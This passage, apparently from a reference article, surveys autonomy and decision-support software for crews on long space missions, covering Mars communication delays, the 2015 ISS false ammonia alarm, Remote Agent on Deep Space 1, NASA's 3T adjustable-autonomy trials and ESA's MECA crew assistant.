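# Autonomy and AI Decision Support for Crews on Long Space Missions

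## How crewed spacecraft are run from Earth, and what distance changes

Autonomy in crewed spaceflight means operating a spacecraft without help from Earth, whether astronauts or software do the work. Crews have needed little autonomy so far because, since NASA's Mercury flights of the 1960s, teams on the ground have monitored each spacecraft, planned its daily activities, sent many of its commands and worked out what to do when equipment failed. Broadly defined, Mission Control includes the flight controllers in Houston and the engineers in their support rooms.

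Running a crewed spacecraft from Earth relies on quick conversation between the crew and the ground. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions. A crew near Mars could wait three-quarters of an hour for the answer to a question. NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and their partners have therefore been developing software that can do some of mission control's work on board. Some of it plans, issues commands and handles faults by itself. Some of it is decision support, which informs or advises a person who makes the decision. NASA calls running a crewed mission without real-time support from the ground "Earth-independent operations".

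NASA had good reason to depend on Earth, because a large ground team let it fly smaller crews in simpler, lighter vehicles at lower cost (Frank, 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence*). *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars* (Valinia, Folta and colleagues, 2023) finds that Mission Control did almost all of the problem-solving and decision-making over sixty years of flights, from Mercury through Apollo and the Space Shuttle to the International Space Station.

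### The four functions of mission operations

Frank divides the work of operating a crewed spacecraft into monitoring, planning, execution and fault management.

Monitoring means determining the spacecraft's state. Controllers turn raw sensor readings into displays for each system, so that one operator watches electrical power while another watches the vehicle's orientation. Planning means deciding what the spacecraft will do and when. It starts days, weeks or even months ahead. For example, one team plans how the Station's solar arrays should turn and another plans what the astronauts will do, and the teams must reconcile the two plans before anyone acts on them. Execution means choosing the next activity, sending the commands and checking the result. On the Station, it includes making sure the astronauts have done their part.

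Fault management (often called FDIR, for fault detection, isolation and recovery) means noticing a fault, locating it and restoring the lost function. One fault can set off many alarms, so controllers look for a common cause before responding to individual alarms, and work out what else the fault will affect. Fault management overlaps with the other mission control functions, because monitoring usually gives the first sign of a fault and a repair requires a new plan and new commands.

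For the Station, people on the ground do nearly all of this. According to Parisi, McTigue and colleagues in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (2024), 15 to 20 system experts in the front room of Mission Control monitor data, command the vehicle and coordinate with the crew. Back rooms hold more specialists in each system, and engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room take on the harder technical investigations. In *From Space to Street*, Vera (2025) counts more than 50 operators on console in the front and back rooms, with about 500 years of combined console experience, and more than 30 engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room, with about 161 more years. They cover 22 disciplines. One anomaly response team meeting brought together 747 years of relevant experience, an average of 17 years per person.

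Astronauts see little of the data that people on the ground watch. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues noted in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* (2022) that Station crews typically have no access to telemetry, the measurements the vehicle radios down, because nobody expects them to monitor it. When something goes wrong, engineers on the ground propose causes and test them one after another. Sometimes they ask an astronaut to take a measurement, and sometimes they change the vehicle's settings without the crew knowing. They then compare possible repairs by risk, benefit, cost and crew time. While an astronaut carries out the chosen repair, people on the ground follow along, often reading the steps aloud, and the astronaut commonly stops to wait for their go-ahead.

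*Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)* (Valinia, Allen and colleagues, 2022), a study by NASA's Engineering and Safety Center, compares this ground team with a notional Mars crew. The more than 85 ground experts had about 660 years of experience in total, while the four astronauts had about 91. The comparison is rough, since the ground figure counts years spent on specific systems and the crew figure counts any relevant work. A stricter count of the crew's experience would probably widen the gap, because astronauts are generalists who learn a little about every system. The study also found that the ground team spends hundreds of person-hours a day watching data and resolving anomalies, which is more than four people who also have to eat, sleep and exercise can supply.

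### Layers of response

When the Station behaves unexpectedly, the first and fastest response is safing, a pre-approved automatic action that puts a system in a safe state before anyone knows the cause. The crew or ground controllers then follow prepared procedures step by step. Finally, experts on the ground handle whatever the software and procedures do not cover.

That happens fairly often, because response procedures are, in Vera's phrase, "one failure deep". Each procedure deals with a single fault in a vehicle that otherwise works. If a second fault follows, or if the first was not what it seemed, the steps may no longer fit, and a controller has to reason. According to Vera, controllers then estimate the time to effect, which is the time between the fault and the harm it will cause if nobody acts. They consider the next worst outcome, so that a repair does not leave the vehicle one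 failure away from disaster. They also ask whether a common cause could explain several symptoms, and look for confirming cues, which are other readings that should have changed if the alarm is true.

Unanticipated anomalies, which have no automatic response or written procedure, need this reasoning most. Urgent ones that required diagnosis from the ground have occurred on the Station about 1.7 times a year. Vera's plan for Mars would automate as much as safety allows and have the crew, with software aids, handle the urgent cases that automation cannot resolve. Mission Control would still handle everything that can wait.

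### Automation and autonomy

Automation is a machine doing a task without a person performing each step. Autonomy is independence from others, in this case from controllers on Earth. An astronaut who repairs a pump from a manual while out of radio contact has autonomy from Earth but uses no automation. A computer on the Station that works through fifty commands after a controller in Houston starts it is highly automated but still depends on Earth.

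Software can also have autonomy from the crew. It may run a spacecraft while nobody is aboard, or act on a fault while the astronauts sleep. Frank distinguishes two aims in NASA's research: "crew autonomy" gives astronauts tools to do the work that flight controllers do now, while "vehicle system management" turns the spacecraft into a robot that can manage itself. The same planning or diagnostic program may serve both. The difference is large for the crew, because a vehicle could become independent of Earth through a transfer of Houston's authority to software, which would leave the crew with no more say in decisions than before. Vera's list of capabilities still missing includes a way for the crew to inhibit onboard autonomy.

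### Delays, blackouts and the loss of a way home

Apollo crews on the Moon waited at least about three seconds for a reply from Earth. For NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon, Parisi and colleagues expected a round-trip delay of 4 to 14 seconds, well above what the distance alone requires. Crews and controllers can still hold a conversation with delays of that size, but controllers can't supervise closely, because an astronaut who reaches for the wrong valve will have turned it before a warning arrives.

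*Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* (McBrayer, Chai and Judd, 2022) calculates the delay along four reference Mars trajectories that leave Earth in 2039. The one-way delay starts near zero, climbs during the outward flight and peaks at 21 to 22 minutes between 400 and 500 days into the mission. While the crew is at Mars, it stays between about 15 and 21 minutes. Support from Earth is therefore weakest around the landing and during surface work.

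About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and the link fails altogether. Charged particles from the Sun distort even radio signals that only pass close to it, so the length of the blackout depends on the radio band. McBrayer and colleagues assumed that contact fails when Mars appears within 2 degrees of the Sun, which gives an average blackout of about 12 days. A band that worked down to 1 degree would cut this to about 3 days, and one that failed at 10 degrees would lengthen it to 67. Each of the four missions had one blackout. Crews with a long stay lost contact for about 13 days while at Mars, and crews with a short stay lost it for 20 or 21 days, a couple of months after leaving Mars. Robots on Mars stand down during blackouts, but a crew has to go on living in its vehicle. A relay satellite on Earth's orbit, well ahead of the planet or behind it, could carry signals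 around the Sun, adding about five minutes each way.

A Mars crew may also split up. In the same reference plans, two of the four astronauts spend 30 days on the surface while the other two stay in orbit. The orbiting vehicle has direct contact with a landing site at 35 degrees north for just under 8 hours at a time, followed by gaps of nearly 17 hours unless other satellites relay the signal.

Distance also makes repairs and evacuation harder. Station crews mostly swap a broken unit for a new one, and the ground can send another on the next cargo ship. Nobody can resupply a vehicle in transit to Mars, so its crew will have to repair more and replace less. According to Vera, three to four weeks after departure on a mission of about three years, getting home would already take a year.

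Few places on Earth combine these conditions. Valinia and colleagues observed in the 2022 study that nuclear submarines go without contact for long periods but carry 50 to 100 people with the expertise they need. Climbers on Everest have few experts among them but soon come down. Valinia and colleagues found no evidence, inside or outside NASA, on how a small group that depends on complex equipment survives a long expedition without real-time engineering support.

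### The time budget

Buckland and colleagues describe the response to an anomaly as a chain. Somebody or something must detect the event, diagnose it, decide on an intervention and carry it out, all in time to save the vehicle and the crew. This can be put as a sum. If the crew asks Earth *n* questions and waits for each answer, and *d* is the one-way delay, the response works only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + (2 × *n* × *d*) < time to effect

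Suppose a fault will cause harm in two hours and dealing with it takes 50 minutes. With a 14-second round trip, the crew could ask about 300 questions in the remaining 70 minutes. With a one-way delay of 22 minutes, each answer takes at least 44 minutes to arrive, so there is time for only one. These figures leave out the time people on Earth need to think. They also assume that the crew stops working while it waits, although it could continue if the next step does not depend on the answer.

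Faults that only the ground can detect are no easier to handle. Houston would learn of the event 22 minutes late, and its first command would arrive 22 minutes after that, based on data that was by then 44 minutes old. Controllers call sending a command without knowing the vehicle's current state "commanding in the blind", and Buckland and colleagues expect them to avoid it even at lunar distance.

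Safing, which puts a spacecraft into a stable state after a fault, gives engineers more time by delaying harm. Resupply does the same. If the Space Station leaks oxygen, engineers can take longer to choose a repair because a cargo ship can bring more. A Mars crew cannot rely on resupply, so it has less time before a fault causes harm, even though advice from Earth takes longer to reach it.

Few experiments have tested how teams work together over the communication delays expected on lunar and Mars missions. In a preliminary review, Parisi and colleagues found 22 papers that met their criteria for studies of two groups working together over a delay. Only one tested a delay in the lunar range, and it concerned air traffic control. Four examined problem-solving under a Mars-like delay, but all used five minutes one way, well below the maximum of about 22 minutes.

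### The false ammonia alarm of 14 January 2015

An alarm on the Station shows how the layers work together and how much the last one depends on quick exchanges. The Station sheds heat through ammonia, which is toxic, so the designers kept it outside. Water carries heat from the equipment inside to heat exchangers on the outer hull, where the heat passes through a metal barrier to the ammonia. If the barrier broke, ammonia could enter the water and then the cabin. *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (Harding, 2015) explains that a fast leak should quickly fill the accumulator, a reservoir in the water loop, to 100 percent. The loop would then burst and the cabin pressure would jump.

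That morning the accumulator reading in Node 2, one of the Station's modules, jumped by 15 percent to a total of 55, and the pressure in the loop rose by about 5 kilopascals. This set off a toxic-atmosphere alarm. Two seconds later, three circuit cards failed a self-test in one of the module's multiplexer/demultiplexers, which are relay computers that collect sensor readings and pass on commands. The card failures also cut off the accumulator reading, the only measurement that would have shown whether the leak was growing.

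Software first turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules to keep ammonia from spreading, according to the flight directors' account in NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers*. The three astronauts in the American segment, Barry Wilmore, Terry Virts and Samantha Cristoforetti, followed a memorised response. They put on masks, moved to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia, and closed the hatch. They then measured the air and found it clean. Meanwhile, controllers shut down the water loop, bypassed the suspect heat exchanger, stopped the pump of the ammonia loop behind it and lowered that loop's pressure.

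Controllers at first saw no rise in cabin pressure and let the crew back into the American segment. When the pressure then rose, they sent the crew out again. CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015) describes the rise as a more convincing sign of a real leak than the first alarm. The emergency response itself most likely caused this apparent confirmation. Stopping the ventilation had changed the air pressure, and the equipment shutdowns and breathing masks may have added to the change.

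No other signs of a leak appeared, and controllers increasingly doubted that there was one. NASASpaceflight's *ISS ammonia leak alarm suspected as false sensor indication* (2015) records Jim Kelly, the controller who spoke to the crew, telling Wilmore, "We're not entirely convinced this is an ammonia leak." Controllers restarted the water loop to check its pressures. They also switched the relay computer off and on again, which restored the missing data, and the accumulator was at its normal level. The only instrument that could have tested the air in the closed segment remotely was unplugged, and the crew couldn't plug it in because they were on the other side of the hatch.

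NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) for that day attributes the alarm to an erroneous indication from the relay computer and records that the crew returned, wearing masks, at 2:06 p.m. Houston time. NASA's accounts differ on whether the alarm sounded at 2:49 or 3:58 a.m., which would make the episode about eleven and a quarter hours long or a little over ten. The flight directors' own account gives nine hours. The precautions took longer to undo, and half of the power loads in Node 2 and in the Japanese and European laboratories were still off on 16 January, according to that day's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (NASA, 2015).

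The table runs the same exchange with a one-way delay of 22 minutes. The times are minimums and allow nothing for thought.

| What happened in 2015 | The same step 22 minutes from Earth |
|---|---|
| Software stops the fans; the crew puts on masks and isolates itself | No change, since neither needs Earth |
| Controllers begin shutting down the cooling loops | The alarm reaches Houston after 22 minutes; the first command takes effect after 44 |
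| The crew reports clean air and gets advice | The advice arrives 44 minutes after the report |
| Controllers see the cabin pressure rise and recall the crew | The recall arrives 44 minutes after the rise |
| Controllers restart the water loop and read its pressures | The readings reach Houston 44 minutes after the command leaves |
| Controllers restart the relay computer and read the accumulator | A further 44 minutes |

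Most of these delays would be tolerable in a false alarm. The two restarts and the final air check, done one after another, would add a little over two hours, which the crew would spend in a safe place. The recall is more troubling, because astronauts who had gone back on Houston's instructions would breathe the suspect air for at least 44 minutes after the pressure rose, unless they could read the pressure and judge it themselves. If the leak had been real and fast, the cooling shutdown would probably have come too late, because ground controllers were responsible for it in 2015. On a Mars vehicle, software or the crew would need to shut down the cooling immediately. If the alarm had come during a communications blackout, the crew would have had to find the faulty computer alone or live for two or three weeks with half the vehicle's cooling off.

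*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) moves the alarm to a spacecraft on its way to Mars. In this scenario, pre-approved software still isolates the ventilation without asking the crew. A program built on a language model then asks the crew what they saw and smelled, and sends a small flying robot with an ammonia sensor into the closed module. Separate diagnostic software ranks the possible causes. The program can gather information fairly freely, but except for pre-approved safing, any action that changes the vehicle, such as restarting the relay computer, requires the crew's approval. A clean reading from the robot does not end the isolation, because it covers only the spot where the robot measured. The prototype ran the whole sequence with a wheeled robot, synthetic telemetry and a simulated ammonia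 reading. This showed that the parts can work together, but Lopez-Francos and colleagues have not yet measured whether such help would let a crew find the faulty computer faster or more reliably.

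## From the late 1990s: onboard reasoning systems and adjustable autonomy

NASA first let onboard software plan a spacecraft's activities and diagnose its faults in May 1999, when Remote Agent, a program from NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory, controlled parts of the uncrewed probe Deep Space 1 during two short runs. When people live inside the machine that the software controls, designers must also decide who is in charge. Engineers at Ames and at Johnson Space Center in Houston were already working on this question, and in 1997 those at Johnson tested one approach in a sealed chamber with four people inside. ESA developed a different approach in the 2000s.

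### Remote Agent

Controllers usually send a probe a list of commands, each with a time to execute it. Remote Agent worked from goals instead. Its goals for the flight were an hour of navigation work a day and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, *Remote Agent Experiment*, 2000). To achieve them, it used a model, a description of the spacecraft's parts and the rules for operating them. Engineers write a new model for each spacecraft, but the reasoning programs that use it stay the same.

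The planner started from the goals and the spacecraft's current state, then added the activities the goals required and the constraints on each activity. Navigation, for example, required photographs of asteroids, and the spacecraft might have to turn to point its camera at each one. Thrusting needed 2,416 watts, a steady heading throughout, and an engine on standby immediately before and after. When the planner reached a dead end, it went back and tried another choice. A plan took 50 to 90 minutes to produce on the probe's computer, so the planner also had to schedule time for its next planning session.

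The executive carried out the plan. It broke each activity into commands, sent them to the ordinary flight software and kept checking that the required conditions still held. If the camera lost power during a set of photographs, the executive would try to switch it back on. Plans gave ranges of times, which left room for such small repairs.

Livingstone, the diagnostic program, monitored commands and sensor readings, worked out which components had failed and recommended repairs. If no repair succeeded, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan that did not use the failed component. Other probes usually waited for controllers to deal with a fault, except during a few critical phases.

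### Finding the fault that best explains the readings

Livingstone used model-based diagnosis. Its model gave every component a small set of modes, some healthy and some faulty. A switch's modes, for instance, included on, off, stuck on and stuck off. Other software first turned raw measurements into broad categories, so that a current of 0.3 amps became "not zero". Livingstone then looked for the most likely combination of modes consistent with both the commands and the readings.

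Suppose the executive commands the camera off. One sensor reports the position of the camera's power switch and another measures the current. If everything works, they should read "off" and zero. Instead, they read "on" and 0.3 amps. A stuck switch alone would explain both readings. If the switch did turn off, both sensors must be wrong.

This comparison of the explanations assumes that the switch sticks once in 1,000 commands and that each sensor is broken one time in 100. These rates are invented, and the calculations ignore how likely a broken sensor is to give one particular reading. The table shows how often the main combinations would occur in 100,000 commands, and what happens to the diagnosis if the current reads zero instead.

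| Explanation | Position "on", current not zero | Position "on", current zero |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Impossible | Impossible |
| Switch stuck, both sensors working | 98 | Impossible |
| Switch off, only the position sensor broken | Impossible | 989 |
| Switch off, both sensors broken | 10 | 10 |
| Switch stuck, only the current sensor broken | 1 | 1 |

If current is still flowing, a stuck switch is about ten times as likely as two broken sensors, even though each sensor fails more often than the switch. If there is no current, the best explanation is a broken position sensor, and the camera needs no repair. Flight controllers weighed confirming cues similarly during the 2015 false ammonia alarm.

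A computer could check every combination in this example, but the flight model had twelve switches with seven modes each, and these alone gave nearly 14 billion combinations. Livingstone therefore tried the most likely combinations first. When it found a contradiction, it also ruled out every other combination that contained the same conflict. It then searched the same model for the easiest way to restore what the executive needed. If a switch would not turn off, that might mean sending the command again.

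Livingstone only had to narrow down a fault far enough to choose a repair. In one test scenario, it could infer from an error in the probe's orientation that one of two thruster valves had stuck closed, but not which one. It could still recommend a change of control mode that worked in either case.

The method can handle some unanticipated anomalies by combining the known faults of different components. Each component also had an "unknown" mode that fitted any behaviour, so Livingstone could detect that a part had failed in an unfamiliar way. However, it could reason only about connections in its model. To explain the ammonia alarm, such a program would have needed a model linking the faulty relay computer to the sensor readings that passed through it. NASA returned to model-based fault tools in its tests with crews during the 2010s.

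### The test on Deep Space 1

The project had several ways to limit Remote Agent. Controllers could send individual commands, send up a plan written on the ground, or let Remote Agent plan for itself. A single command, from Earth or from the probe's ordinary fault protection, would shut it down. The team set Remote Agent to react to faults slightly sooner than the fault protection did. If Remote Agent failed to fix a fault in time, the fault protection would stop it and take over.

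The team had intended to build confidence with a 12-hour run of a plan from the ground. An unrelated fault put the probe into safe mode on 6 May and the team lost about a week, so they went straight to a two-day run with onboard planning on 17 May.

The planner soon surprised its developers by reversing its choices far more often than it had in a rehearsal the day before, under what they thought were the same conditions. The resulting plan was correct. They later discovered that the probe's file of target asteroids differed from the copy on the ground, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues conceded that their discomfort resembled the objections of autonomy's critics.

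The team simulated faults by feeding the software false readings. When the camera appeared to be stuck on, the executive repeatedly tried to switch it off, and the planner then produced a new plan that left it on. The spacecraft turned towards asteroids, took photographs and started the ion engine.

At about 7 a.m. on 18 May, the team realised that Remote Agent had not stopped the engine on time. The executive ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that a computer works through in parallel. Two of them were each waiting for a signal from the other, a condition called a deadlock. Programmers prevent this by allowing only one thread at a time to run certain sections of code, but Remote Agent's programmers had left out this protection in one place. The deadlock depended on small differences in timing and had never occurred on the ground, although the same two threads had raced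 each other there thousands of times.

The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the executive still accepted individual commands. Controllers used these commands to gather information and then ended the run, with an estimated 70 percent of the objectives complete. By late afternoon they had found the cause, and they soon had a correction. Overnight, they designed and tested a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. The project's managers approved the new run but rejected the correction because it had not been tested enough. They judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur within six hours.

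The problem did not recur on 21 May, but a message about the engine never reached Remote Agent, so the software's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error did no harm and the run finished, although the team had not found the cause when they wrote their report.

Bernard and colleagues concluded that Remote Agent had met all of its objectives. These were fairly narrow, since the team had chosen the faults in advance and modelled only some of the probe's systems. The two real faults arose in Remote Agent's own code and in its link to the flight software, outside Livingstone's model, which described the spacecraft's hardware. The program's developers had to find the deadlock from Earth, which took them most of a day, and a crew near Mars would not have them aboard.

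Ground tests had also shown how hard such software is to check. The planner might have had to make a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. The team tested 88 cases at and around the times when the plan's structure would change. From these they estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of possible start times, and they prepared procedures in case it did. They had no method for predicting how Remote Agent would behave in an unfamiliar situation. Bernard told the journalist John McHale that the program could not learn or replace a human, and that NASA was not ready to give software complete control of an expensive spacecraft.

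### Adjustable autonomy and the sealed chamber

Crews have to clean, calibrate and repair life-support equipment while it keeps them alive, so an on-off switch for the whole control system is of limited use. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, proposed software whose autonomy, including its independence from the crew, could change while it was running.

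Software can have more autonomy in several ways. It can accept more complex commands, control more subsystems, run for longer without help, or override a person in more situations, as when a rover rejects a command that would tip it over. A person, another system or the software itself may change the level of autonomy. Adjustable autonomy therefore does not guarantee that the crew makes the final decision. The rules that the designers choose determine who does.

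The argument for automation was that the crew would have too little time to look after everything themselves. A NASA reference plan for 600 days on Mars allowed each astronaut one hour a day for monitoring, maintenance and repair. In a chamber test at Johnson that lasted about 90 days, the crew spent roughly an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair alone, even though engineers supported them around the clock. A Mars base would also have many more systems to maintain. The argument for letting people intervene was that nobody could foresee everything a mission would encounter. Software that can call for human help is also easier to build than software that can handle every situation alone.

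Johnson's control software, called 3T, had three layers, or "tiers". The bottom layer consisted of simple control loops, such as one that might add acid or base to keep water at a set acidity. The middle layer, the sequencer, turned these loops on and off, changed their settings and responded to the results. If a heater failed to warm a room, for example, the sequencer could turn on a second one. The top layer planned ahead and divided scarce resources among competing uses.

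3T had its main trial with people in the autumn of 1997, when four people lived in a closed chamber at Johnson for 91 days. Plants in a separate chamber turned carbon dioxide from the crew's breath and from burnt waste into oxygen. 3T moved the gases between the crew, the plants and the incinerator. Its planner allocated stored oxygen between breathing and burning, and scheduled an airlock that both the crops and the incinerator needed. Its sequencer controlled the flow of gas and ran recovery procedures when something went wrong. 3T ran day and night for 73 days.

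A person could take over from the software at either of the upper two layers, by choosing the strategy in place of the planner or by ordering the individual steps in place of the sequencer. A person could also take over a single function. For example, a test engineer who wanted to try a new way of moving oxygen could turn off automatic oxygen control, rearrange the flow by hand and later return control to the software. Meanwhile, the software kept managing carbon dioxide and did not overwrite the engineer's commands. When someone removed a sensor for calibration, the software adapted to work without it. It could also ask people for information that only they had, such as laboratory results.

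Dorais and colleagues report a large saving in labour. In earlier tests, engineers spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support control station. In 1997, gas transfer took 6 to 8 hours of shift work a week, plus 6 hours for each waste burn, which took place every four days, and 3 hours for each harvest. The comparison overstates the saving because the earlier figure covers all of life support and the later one only gas transfer. Test engineers supervised the software and took over from it, so the trial did not show whether a busy crew could do the same.

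Astronauts did try another 3T program, which followed the procedures for the Space Shuttle's robotic arm and looked for faults and missed steps. It ran on the ground during two flights in 1996 and 1997, without the crew's knowledge, and kept track of the crew's work even when data dropped out or they skipped a procedure. Astronauts who later saw it on a simulator reacted well. The Shuttle's computers could not yet support automatic operation of the arm, so the astronauts asked the developers to concentrate on displays for manual operation.

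### ESA's electronic partners

The design of ESA's Mission Execution Crew Assistant (MECA) started from the astronauts' needs. Its designers, at the Dutch research organisation TNO and several companies, proposed a personal electronic partner, or "ePartner", for each crew member, linked to the other ePartners, the habitat and the rovers. *The Mission Execution Crew Assistant*, by Neerincx, Lindenberg and colleagues, lists the system's functions as health management, diagnosis, prediction, collaboration, resource management, planning and "sense-making" (helping people interpret an unclear situation).

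An ePartner would monitor the astronaut as well as the equipment. It would estimate mental workload from how much of the time the astronaut was busy, how often they switched tasks and how complex the tasks were. It would also consider their emotional state. In the designers' main scenario, the heater in an astronaut's spacesuit fails while he is collecting rocks on Mars. He and his ePartner diagnose the fault while a colleague checks his suit for ice. The ePartner predicts hypothermia, calls for help and advises another team to start walking.

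SCOPE, an earlier ESA-funded system for laboratory equipment on the Station, already shared diagnosis with the astronaut. According to Neerincx's *Situated Cognitive Engineering for Crew Support in Space*, it could request a measurement from the astronaut when its sensors left the cause uncertain. It chose what to ask for based on the effort required and how much the answer would narrow the possibilities. It then recalculated the likely faults and, when one was probable enough, displayed it with a suitable repair procedure. In the camera example above, an astronaut could resolve the uncertainty by checking whether the camera was still running.

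Neerincx and colleagues expected astronauts to depend heavily on MECA, so they wanted its displays to explain its inner workings through simple models the crew could understand. A later version linked physical parts to the mission's purpose through a hierarchy of processes, tasks and functions, so it could explain that a stuck wheel threatened the mission because it would drain the rover's battery. The designers held that "the astronauts remain in control". The ePartner could warn, suggest and call for help, while people chose what to do.

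In the first evaluation, 15 participants worked through a scenario in a virtual environment. According to Neerincx, the results generally supported the designers' claims about effectiveness, ease of learning, situation awareness and trust. Crew acceptance of software that senses mental load and emotion remained an open problem. He also called for longer trials with isolated crews and more astronauts. An earlier experiment with 45 students suggests that practice matters. Help navigating a laboratory interface at first made them faster but less successful, and their success improved with experience.

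A longer trial took place during Mars-500, a simulated Mars mission in which a crew spent 520 days in isolation. *Improving crew support methods in human-machine teams for long-durations missions* (Smets, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) describes the results. Two groups of three played games and practised procedures for half an hour every other week. MECA recorded their performance, moods and relations with one another, and gave simple feedback. The data came from questionnaires, written messages and webcam images of the crew members' faces, according to ESA's *Mars500 gaming helps develop electronic helpers for deep space crews*.

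The crew found MECA's functions generally useful, but its content, usability and appeal needed work before it could greatly improve performance. The two groups differed in how readily they expressed changes in mood, and individuals differed in what they forgot, so Smets and colleagues recommended tailoring the support to each person. The crew also needed richer material over so many months, and restrictions on how they could play the games made them less willing to take part. Half an hour of games and practice every two weeks could show whether people would keep using such an assistant, but not whether they would follow its advice, or rightly reject it, when a vehicle was failing.

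In October 2015, ESA tested software that advised people during a simulated rover breakdown (*Test breakdown of rover*, 2015). At ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands, participants including the astronaut Léopold Eyharts played a rover driver and a commander in a Mars habitat. One of the rover's wheels stuck, which would drain its battery faster. They could swap the battery, try to repair the wheel, or put up their storage tent closer to home, where it would be less useful. According to ESA's *Simulated Mars rover failure puts astronaut ePartners to test*, some sessions used an active ePartner, which warned of the danger, proposed alternatives and could caution people that they might be stressed or overworked. Other sessions used a passive version of the same software. All four participants were ESA employees, and ESA's accounts do not report which version led to better decisions. CIMON,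 a conversational robot, later brought the idea of an electronic companion to the Station.

### Override and understanding

The American engineers built override into the control system, specifying which functions a person could take over and what the software must then leave alone. MECA mostly gave advice, so an astronaut could refuse it by doing something else. Ignoring the ePartner would no longer be enough if it controlled equipment. ESA expected a future version to connect directly to hardware such as the rover, but in the 2015 test engineers carried out the astronauts' commands by hand. The trial therefore did not test how a crew would stop an ePartner that was doing the wrong thing.

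The American systems had complementary weaknesses. In the Johnson chamber, manual commands passed through the same software that ran the automatic control, so a software failure could have disabled both. Deep Space 1 had a shutdown command that worked from outside Remote Agent, but it could only stop the whole program. A life-support system needs both manual control of individual devices and an independent way to shut off the software, because a crew may want to take over one pump during normal operation or cut off software that is faulty. It also needs a simpler underlying system to keep the air breathable after the software stops, as the ordinary flight software kept Deep Space 1 safe.

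MECA's designers gave more attention to explanation and made it a requirement from the beginning. Remote Agent's explanations served specialists on the ground. One display coloured each component on a spacecraft diagram according to its condition. Another plotted the planner's search, which is how the team noticed the planner's odd behaviour on the first day. Dorais and colleagues foresaw that crews would be frustrated if they could not tell why a system behaved as it did or predict what it would do next. Their account of the 1997 test gives the hours of work the software saved but includes no measure of how well the engineers understood it.

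## 2011 to 2020: NASA tests of crews running their own systems

In the late 1990s, NASA's engineers mostly tested onboard reasoning software themselves. From 2011, the agency's Autonomous Mission Operations project, later renamed Autonomous Systems and Operations, gave crews similar software. Its engineers first used a mock habitat in Houston to measure how a communication delay affects people working as Station crews do. They then gave astronauts on the Station some of the controllers' work, such as checking the health of a water analyser and starting up a rack of equipment. In separate tests, astronauts planned their own working days.

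### Two hours in the Deep Space Habitat

In May and June 2012, four crews of four took turns in the Deep Space Habitat, a mock-up of a spacecraft's living and working quarters at Johnson Space Center. An astronaut commanded each crew, and experienced trainers and flight controllers took the other three places. Ground controllers at eight consoles supported them. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes the tests.

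Every run used the same two-hour schedule of 12 activities, set on an imagined flight home from an asteroid. The crew pumped water into a tank for the plants, searched the outside of the vehicle for meteor damage with a camera, cleaned an exercise machine and replaced air filters. Some of the work depended on the ground; for example, the crew could not use the exercise machine until controllers had examined photographs of it.

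In some runs nothing went wrong. In others, a valve jammed fully open after 30 minutes and a power converter failed 45 minutes later, or a crew member acted out the symptoms of a kidney stone or urinary retention. The experimenters delayed signals each way by 1.2 or 5 seconds to represent the Moon, 50 seconds for a near-Earth asteroid and 300 seconds for Mars, which is towards the short end of what a Mars crew would face. They left the lunar delays out of their analysis because they could not separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the crews' training.

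Each crew first worked much as Station crews do today. They could talk to the ground but not send text messages, their procedures were static documents, and their alarms showed only that a reading had gone outside its limits. The crews later repeated the same combinations of delay and scenario with new software that let them send text messages. Electronic procedures kept track of the crew's place, displayed the relevant readings and let the crew send commands directly from the page, while controllers followed the crew's progress on their own screens. The Advanced Caution and Warning System identified the likely cause of faults in the electrical system and recommended a procedure.

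After each run, people rated their workload from 1 to 10. Ratings up to 3 meant the workload was satisfactory, and ratings from 4 to 6 meant it needed reducing. Without the new software, the crews' average rating rose from 3.25 with a 50-second delay to 4.1 with a 300-second delay. With the software, the average fell slightly as the delay grew.

Frank and colleagues found that a longer delay increased workload for crews using today's methods, and that the software removed that increase (p < 0.01 for the interaction between delay and software). Neither the delay nor the software had a significant effect on crew workload overall. Among the four busiest controllers, workload rose with delay whether or not they had the software and was lower with it, but both effects fell just short of statistical significance. Frank and colleagues concluded that delay increases workload and that the software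 reduces it, which is a broader claim than their crew statistics support.

The participants' comments help explain the results. While waiting for an answer, crew members started other tasks, lost their place in procedures and had to write things down in case the ground asked them to repeat a message. With text, they could read the answer when they were ready. Both crews and controllers found it significantly easier to coordinate with the new software, and they communicated less overall, even counting texts. Controllers liked seeing which step the crew had reached, but some found that the extra windows gave them more to monitor.

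The crews completed about one fewer activity at the longer delay, and the software had no clear effect on this number. Frank and colleagues suggest that people had enough spare capacity to finish their work by trying harder. Participants rated the simulation's realism 3.1 out of 5, often because the habitat's systems were much simpler than a real spacecraft's. On a more complicated vehicle, a delay might therefore reduce the amount of work crews complete as well as increase their effort, although the study did not test this.

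Practice could explain some of the benefit, because the crews always used the new software second, when they already knew the schedule. It would not easily explain why the benefit was clearest at the longest delay. The crews also received all the new aids at once, so the experiment could not show which ones mattered. Frank and colleagues recommended testing each aid separately.

The crews had enough freedom to act that one member finished a recommended procedure before the ground's confirmation arrived. A controller remarked that the software's directions had left the ground little to do except agree. This greater independence from Earth made the quality of the software's diagnosis more important, since the crew might finish acting on a mistake before anyone in Houston could object.

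### Tracing many alarms to one fault

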